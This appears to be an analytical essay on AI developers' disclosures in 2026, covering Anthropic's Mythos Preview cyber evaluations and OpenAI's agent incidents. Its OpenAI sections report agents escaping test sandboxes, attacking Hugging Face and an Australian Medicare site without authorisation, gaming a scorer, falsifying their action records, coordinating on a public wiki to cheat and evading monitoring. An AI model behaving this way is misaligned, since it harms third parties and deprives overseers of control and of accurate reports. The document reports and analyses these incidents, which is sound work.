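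Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a better argument. The institute is a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. It gains attention by exposing hype but has no model to sell. In press comments collected by AI Now, Khlaaf pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated tools. Both omissions matter, because a program that flagged every line of code would find every flaw. She added that the restricted release kept independent experts from evaluating the claims.

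Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews. That many reviews could still support a fairly precise estimate if the reports were chosen at random. If 90 percent of such a sample were sound, the true share would probably lie within about four percentage points of 90. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how Anthropic picked the 198.

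The harshest critic was the security blog flyingpenguin, which judged the story to be "ALL marketing". Its *The Boy That Cried Mythos* examined a test in which Mythos Preview attacked the Firefox browser. The target was one component of Firefox, without the barriers that normally contain an attack, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found the flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. This is a fair correction for anyone who believed that the model had broken into a working browser, but it doesn't apply to the flaws that Mythos Preview found elsewhere.

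While some in the security business were sceptical, Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, wrote the day after the announcement that the model was "in a different league", according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Security professionals get more work when attacks seem likely, and Mogull was then relying largely on what Anthropic had published.

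### Whether the model could do what Anthropic claimed

The most useful outside check came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which designed its own tests. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

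Ten attempts are not many, but they are enough to separate those two models. If Opus 4.6 had also had a 30 percent chance of finishing on each attempt, it would have failed all ten only about 3 percent of the time.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, an attempt that used all of them would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. With three successes in ten, that is about $8,000 to $42,000 per completed attack. A criminal gang could afford this, but hiring a person for the 20 hours of work might be cheaper.

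The simulated network was also much easier to attack than a well-run real one, because it had no defensive software and no staff watching for intruders. The test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, and AISI had given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation of industrial equipment, Cooling Tower, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

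AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes at least a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before. In July, however, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut can score higher than its skill deserves, which is another reason to treat small differences as weak evidence.

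AISI may have a budget motive to find danger, as Niskanen would expect of a government tester, and it depends on developers for early access. But it published the model's failures as well as its successes, and it stated the limits of its simulations more plainly than most of the press did.

On 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic answered at least part of Khlaaf's complaint about false positives. Mythos Preview had by then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those serious ones. They found that 90.6 percent were real and that 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. About 28 percent were therefore real flaws that the model had rated too highly.

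These are good results for an automated tool, if the sample was fair. Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 1,752, and it was working with the firms that checked them.

The partners' accounts also favour the model, though most of them reached the public through Anthropic. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious, and thought the model produced fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. flyingpenguin's *The National Academies Launders Mythos* objects that Mozilla's official advisory supports only three. Browser makers often group many small memory faults under one public entry, so the two counts may not conflict. The blog also notes that several of the companies on trial access were investors in Anthropic, so their praise deserves less weight.

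The figures look worse where maintainers did the checking without Anthropic's help. In October Anthropic launched a free scanning service that sends its reports straight to the open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports about curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws at all and that 6 were minor, and had yet to judge the other 9. Anthropic was then claiming that 94.2 percent of its checked findings were real. But one project is a tiny sample, and Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, notes that the service uses other Claude models as well as Mythos, so the curl results can't be pinned on Mythos alone. (Gooding's employer, Socket, is a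 security vendor that has Anthropic as a customer. VulnCheck is a security vendor too.)

This evidence makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made up the ability. The model found many real flaws and completed an attack that no earlier model had completed. The claim that it surpassed nearly all human experts is less well supported, because nobody gave human experts and the model the same software and budget and compared what they found.

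### Whether other models could do the same

A good deal of the evidence that cheaper models could match Mythos Preview comes from AISLE, which sells a rival AI system for finding software flaws. AISLE's Stanislav Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reported that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when he tried them on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. His later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, is openly an advertisement.

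Many sceptics cited his first test, which was generous to the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that he had shown them the relevant code and hinted at what kind of flaw to look for. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noticed that the models flagged the flaw in all 18 trials where there was one, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 trials where there was none. If one stretch of code in a thousand contained a serious flaw, a tool with that record would produce 667 reports for every thousand stretches it checked, and one of them would be right.

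Fort's second attempt, *System Over Model*, was more convincing. Fort ran a simple scanner over the entire core of two operating systems, FreeBSD and OpenBSD, without choosing the code in advance. Cheap models found real flaws this way, including the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had made famous. A researcher who writes as clearbluejar then tried Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that anyone can download. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but that it turned up among many false alarms when he ran the scan again.

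A more controlled experiment gave the sceptics less support. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, telling them which file to search but not what to look for. Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, found the FreeBSD flaw once and none of the others. Kimi K2, an open model, submitted many guesses and found nothing. Models have repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw in these tests, so it may have been the easiest of the published flaws. But it wasn't the only one a cheaper model could find. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an academic tool, running on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, that also found an encryption-library flaw first reported by Mythos. This took a little over two hours and cost $1.39.

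In all these rediscoveries, the researchers knew there was something to find and roughly where. Spotting a flaw is also different from proving that it can do damage. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports 360 runs in which twelve setups of open models tried to reproduce known flaws. The models correctly named the faulty function in nearly all the runs. Failures came when they had to build the exact input that would trigger the flaw, and on the harder tasks no model below a certain size succeeded.

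A large rival closed the gap much faster than small models did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already available to everybody.

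Anthropic had said that such abilities would soon spread, so it never claimed a lasting monopoly. On 7 April, Mythos Preview seems to have been ahead of all other models at carrying out a long cyberattack from beginning to end. Its lead in finding individual flaws was smaller, and perhaps depended on how much effort others had put into the software around their models. Open models were further behind. AISI measured their lag in cyber ability at four to seven months, which would put the arrival of open equivalents of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

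### Whether holding it back reduced harm

Restricting the model could help only if defenders used the time to fix flaws before attackers got something similar. The large companies probably did benefit, since they could fix their own products as soon as they found a fault. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May, and some asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security with no competing model to sell, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that "there's something fishy about the data." He thought it a big problem that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

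The numbers looked even worse by 2 November, when Anthropic's public ledger of flaws listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, with 419 findings withdrawn. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who has followed the ledger since it appeared, called this a staggering failure, but the comparison is misleading because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that Anthropic had reported only about 2,100 flaws that were still awaiting a fix, against 202 fixed. On those figures maintainers had fixed about a tenth of the flaws reported to them, which is poor but not absurd. The ledger also seems to miss many fixes, since Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed.

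More than 1,600 of the findings had become duplicates by November, nearly all of them since September. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in the queue. If he is right, the delay wasted part of the head start, and Anthropic was not the only one able to find these flaws.

He also found evidence of real attacks using only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws, and concluded that the facts did not support the claimed danger, but the low number doesn't justify that conclusion. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws anyway, and the number would be low whether defenders were finding and fixing the dangerous flaws first or the flaws had never been much use to attackers. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and attacks that someone with unrestricted access to Mythos Preview might have carried out on flaws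 still missing from the catalogue.

Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a published patch gives attackers a blueprint of the flaw it repairs. Anyone slow to install updates may be worse off for a while. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (2026), Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras made a related complaint about fairness, that large companies heard first and workers and watchdogs had no say.

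A wider release would have given the model to more defenders as well as more attackers. Anthropic's own figures give some idea of how much defenders might have gained. In three weeks, business customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Only 75 serious open-source flaws had been patched by the same date, but companies can repair their own software much more easily, and the larger figure covers flaws of every severity.

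Limiting a model's customers also doesn't control what the model does during testing. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations without permission. In October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain.

The case for withholding the model is plausible but unproven. Its three-week head start over a comparable public model gave a company like Mozilla time to fix a great deal, but most volunteers needed much longer. Anthropic could not have known in April how short the head start would be.

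### What Anthropic gained and gave up

The announcement brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity. It also gave security teams at some of the world's largest companies access to the model, which they would pay for once the free usage ran out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part and also sold access to the model through their cloud services. Anthropic used the announcement to tell governments that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, an argument it had already made for restricting chip sales to China.

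According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale on 1 June, one day before it expanded the programme. The dates alone are weak evidence of a commercial motive, because the filing came eight weeks after the original announcement and a company preparing a share sale has reason to want good news all year round. The rise in Anthropic's revenue that spring does not show what the publicity was worth either, because demand for its other models was growing anyway.

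However, Anthropic gave up sales by giving a limited group free use of its best model instead of selling it to every customer from April. The $100 million value placed on that use overstates the sacrifice, because it is based on Anthropic's retail price, not the cost of providing the service. A model that sells at $125 per million output tokens is also presumably expensive to run. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it may have been unable to serve everyone in April anyway, in which case withholding the model cost it much less.

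Anthropic took a bigger risk in choosing whom to invite. Google builds competing models, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and both employ some of the best security researchers in the world. If Anthropic had made alarming claims about an ordinary model, these companies would have found out within days. The invitations are therefore good evidence that Anthropic believed what it said about the model's abilities, but weaker evidence that it believed secrecy was necessary. It would have had the same reasons to invite these companies if it had only wanted customers, and it was selling a related model to the public about two months later.

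## OpenAI's silences, late disclosures and pauses, 2024 to 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it publicised flaws in other people's software. A developer has much less reason to publicise its own failures, and between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI kept quiet about several of its failures for weeks or months. In 2026 it also twice stopped training its most capable models, which put it at some disadvantage.

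### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

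Such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in vested equity and sees a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel it if he spoke. Speaking would then cost him $200,000 on average, while most of the benefit would go to other people. The secrecy of the agreement also made his silence misleading, because outsiders who don't know that former staff are afraid to talk may assume that there is nothing bad to report.

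Getahun notes in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Vox's report followed the departure of two prominent employees. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely.

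OpenAI gave way within about a week. On 23 May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The agreements make sense for a company that is comfortable with alarm about AI in general but not with criticism of itself. Frightened former employees could have helped OpenAI spread alarm, if that was all it wanted. But someone who leaves because he thinks AI is dangerous may also say that OpenAI is handling the danger badly, which investors would not like to hear.

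On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four still employed there signed anonymously. The signatories argued that developers know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, but much of what worried the signatories was legal.

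They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding equity
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

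The letter mentions human extinction, but its requests would be reasonable even if AI posed only ordinary dangers. California's SB 53 later required large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The law protects safety staff who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company, but not those who go to the public.

### The attack on Hugging Face

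OpenAI's silences in 2026 concerned its agents, copies of a model that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. That spring and summer, OpenAI trained and tested unreleased models in computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Some agents got out anyway, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given these agents exercises from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

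The table shows who knew what and when. Most of the dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates for a separate breach in Australia come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
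|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI sees some of this |
| 18 June | An agent opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare website | Nobody notices |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and restarts its tests | The security team, whose leaders do not grasp what the agents have been doing |
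| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the public a day later |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI documents the Medicare breach | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the website | The agency, which reads the email the next day |
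| 19 September | Ministers pass on the news | The prime minister's office |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, takes this detail from OpenAI's technical report. The inquiry suggests that OpenAI was ignorant rather than hiding what it knew, at least that week.

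OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The statement accurately described an alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had found the attack, stopped it and told the public. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference in August that, after investigating, it had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. OpenAI found that the credentials no longer worked, and so learned that its agents had been behind the attack.

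OpenAI left the warning signs of May and June out of its July announcement, but disclosed them in the Black Hat talk and the technical report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported after the talk that staff had missed the misbehaviour for weeks, and that the agents escaped again two days after staff cleaned up the system. OpenAI deserves some credit for revealing this, since nobody outside the company had the records.

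OpenAI also changed its description of the model mainly responsible for the attack. On 21 July the company called it a pre-release model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. A week later OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and by 26 August it was describing the model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. The first description made the model sound more formidable, and the later ones kept the attack from damaging the reputation of OpenAI's next product.

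### What the outside reviewers could and could not check

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined the attack at OpenAI's invitation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

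They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had assumed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

They also corrected the motive OpenAI had given in July, which was that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had got an answer, so the attack could not have improved their marks. Some of the agents also falsified records of their own actions, and the researchers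 found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they assessed.

This account is more disturbing than OpenAI's first one, because the agents were trying to deceive whoever judged their work. Since it came from an outside check, it is some evidence that OpenAI had not exaggerated in July.

The review could not establish whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and repairs, so the researchers relied on OpenAI for the dates on which its staff noticed things. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work, worth about $400,000. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they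 stood by their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller records after they pointed out gaps.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the prompt that gave the agents their task. Without it, outsiders cannot judge how far the instructions encouraged the agents to go. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, had already criticised Anthropic's claims about Mythos. She told a programme described by the AI Now Institute that talk of "rogue" machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful. OpenAI's own findings support much of what she said about responsibility. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The attack was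 therefore a failure of management, but the models were still capable enough to break into Hugging Face's systems.

### Medicare and the German wiki

The Australian breach began when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then tried a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read internal program files, listed others and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

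OpenAI discovered the breach while searching records of billions of old runs, and waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It then wrote to an address where members of the public report security problems. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public later in September, called how OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable.

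The website's owner needed to know about the flaw to repair it, so the usual reason for keeping an unrepaired flaw secret did not apply to them. Anyone else could have used the same flaw during those 29 days. The email arrived at 2.42 am Australian time, when it was still 9 September in California. OpenAI called on Congress that same day to make developers report serious incidents.

The government was slow too. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the site offline, and it rated the impact as "low". On 18 September its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. So the government, like OpenAI, wanted to control the timing, at least in the last few days.

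Around then OpenAI set itself deadlines for publishing disclosures, six business days for simple cases and twelve for those needing a little investigation. If the twelve days had started when OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, they would have ended on 28 August.

Jason Kwon, who had written OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Altman declined to appear. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, and he supported compulsory reporting. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. This makes the email better evidence of candour than the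 admission about Hugging Face, whose staff already had the attackers' traces and might have identified OpenAI themselves.

By the time OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, however, it had reason to expect that others would find such incidents. In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the open web for signs of stray agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, where OpenAI's agents had been swapping ways to cheat since May. The Next Web reports that nobody had tipped the researchers off. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known for weeks but said nothing until Reuters published the story on 4 September.

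### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. Smaller runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune (2026), so the pause cost OpenAI no immediate sales.

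OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays" without giving a figure. By October, its search through old records used about 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day, or about $3 per chip per hour. If the August pause had left 100,000 such chips idle (an invented number), two weeks at that rate would have cost roughly $100 million. The real figure may be much lower, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work, or higher if the delay allowed a competitor to win customers.

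The precautions that outlast a pause are easier to measure. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models being monitored, or about one extra chip for every five running a model. This is a good signal in Spence's sense, because the extra computing would be wasted if the models were harmless but may prevent another break-in if they are dangerous.

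The second pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents misbehaved on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI later said that the pause had followed a different incident in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause must have started around 20 September, five days before it became public. At the same invented rate, it would have cost about $80 million.

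OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For three weeks, it could benefit from any goodwill the pause had earned even though training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, which found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

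In its own tests during the pause, OpenAI also found ways for agents to get out, and closed them. It then said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI lost whatever GPT-6.1 would have earned beyond what customers spent on its existing models instead, an amount nobody outside the company can calculate. Many businesses would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the decision may have been ordinary quality control as well as a sacrifice for safety.

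### Why OpenAI paused

A sincerely cautious company would stop when it found signs of danger, whether or not anyone else knew. At first OpenAI did not. Its staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, restarted tests within days of the incident in early July, and stopped only after Hugging Face went public. Poor communication could explain this, because the leaders who handled the July incident apparently did not understand what another team had seen in May. The September pause is much more consistent with caution. OpenAI says it stopped work over an escape that no outsider seems to have reported, and that it did so days before telling the public.

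Lawyers might have recommended the same pauses. A second attack like the one in July would make OpenAI look reckless in court, and the company could foresee investigations from the day it admitted responsibility. In late August the attorney general of Alabama sent it a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Australia began to consider whether the Medicare breach was a crime. But a company worried mainly about lawsuits would choose its words carefully, and OpenAI did so only in places. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post summarising the report it wrote that they "should have", which would be much more useful to a plaintiff. Fear of legal action may explain the slow disclosures better than it explains the pauses.

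OpenAI described the August pause in the past tense and announced the September one several days late. If it had paused for publicity, it would have announced each pause immediately. It did use the incidents to advertise, however. Its July statement described the attack as evidence of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. OpenAI could have written this without stopping any training, so the advertising does little to explain the pauses, though it may have made them easier to accept.

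A developer short of money might also present a slowdown as caution to spend less on chips and data centres. To save much this way, it would have to pause for a long time and buy less computing. Pauses of 14 and 11 days save little, because a company pays for chips it has bought or leased even when they are idle. OpenAI was also adding new work for its chips, and Kwon told the inquiry that the share of its computing devoted to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". This explanation would need evidence that OpenAI cancelled orders at about the same time.

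Either caution or legal fear would have led OpenAI to stop in July and August, so it is hard to separate the two. The September pause is better evidence of caution, although that evidence relies on OpenAI's own account of the dates, and prosecutors were watching then too.

### What OpenAI disclosed by choice

Outsiders revealed the facts that most damaged OpenAI's reputation. A journalist revealed the exit agreements, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into, and two researchers revealed the activity on the German wiki. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this attempt when it disclosed milder misconduct on government sites.

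OpenAI volunteered that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that it had missed warning signs. It also volunteered the Medicare breach, but only to the Australian government. In September it published six other cases of worrying behaviour, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of them would probably never have found out otherwise. But nearly all of these disclosures came after Hugging Face had exposed the first attack. Before then OpenAI said little about its agents' escapes, partly because it had not understood them.

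OpenAI therefore mostly said too little about its own conduct, and said it too late, even as it called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. The known cases cannot show how much it still withholds, because they exclude any incident that OpenAI kept quiet and nobody else found. Its review of old tests goes back only to November 2025.

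## Anthropic's warnings and its share sale in 2026

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had to explain its own accidents in 2026, and it did so while preparing to sell shares. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It filed the public version on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. During this period, the company and its staff described the dangers of AI to the public, other developers and potential investors.

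### What Anthropic's people told the public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, a news site, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who works on safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

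Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Leaving a company that is about to go public and promising to give away the shares is a better signal of sincerity than signing an open letter. Someone who expects AI to kill him within ten years loses less by giving up money than someone who expects a long retirement, so the signal meets Spence's condition that the sacrifice be smaller for a person who believes the warning. But Coxon also became famous, and a pledge does not guarantee a donation. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less by making his statement. Whether he gave up anything depends on whether such talk raises or lowers the company's value, which is disputed.

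Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had given a higher figure a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He included severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems in this, as well as threats to human existence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, a narrower outcome than the one Amodei described. Amodei's figure is therefore hard to compare with Hubinger's.

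In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disowned this account almost immediately. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares leads a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build superhuman AI, so he has reasons to want a blunter answer. Still, few viewers would have guessed that "not all that high" might mean one in four. Amodei may have lowered his estimate, or he may have been speaking more carefully because a share sale was pending.

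He was much less guarded in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of nearly 4,000 words published on 12 September. He argued that an extra year or two, used for research on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside each developer
- agreement within the industry on how fast to proceed
- cooperation between governments

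Anthropic committed to the first step, letting outsiders in, whatever its competitors did. That commitment was substantial because it risks embarrassing the company, but the other two steps are the ones that would delay products. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

American law restricts what a company may publish to promote its shares before it registers them, and lawyers usually advise executives to say little during that period. Parts of Amodei's message that month could work as advertising for Anthropic, although an essay asking the whole industry to slow down is an odd way to promote a company that makes money by selling new models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, and an investor could easily read that as a forecast of how good the product would be.

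### A dropped pledge, three breaches and a partial pause

Anthropic had weakened its main promise about slowing down well before the essay. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, and earlier versions pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

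Developers usually argue that if careful companies hold back, worse ones will build the technology. This is a respectable argument for the change, but it was just as good when Anthropic first made the pledge. The difference was that the dangerous models were now closer and a pause would cost more. OpenAI similarly proposed strict regulation while legislation was remote and weaker regulation when a vote was near.

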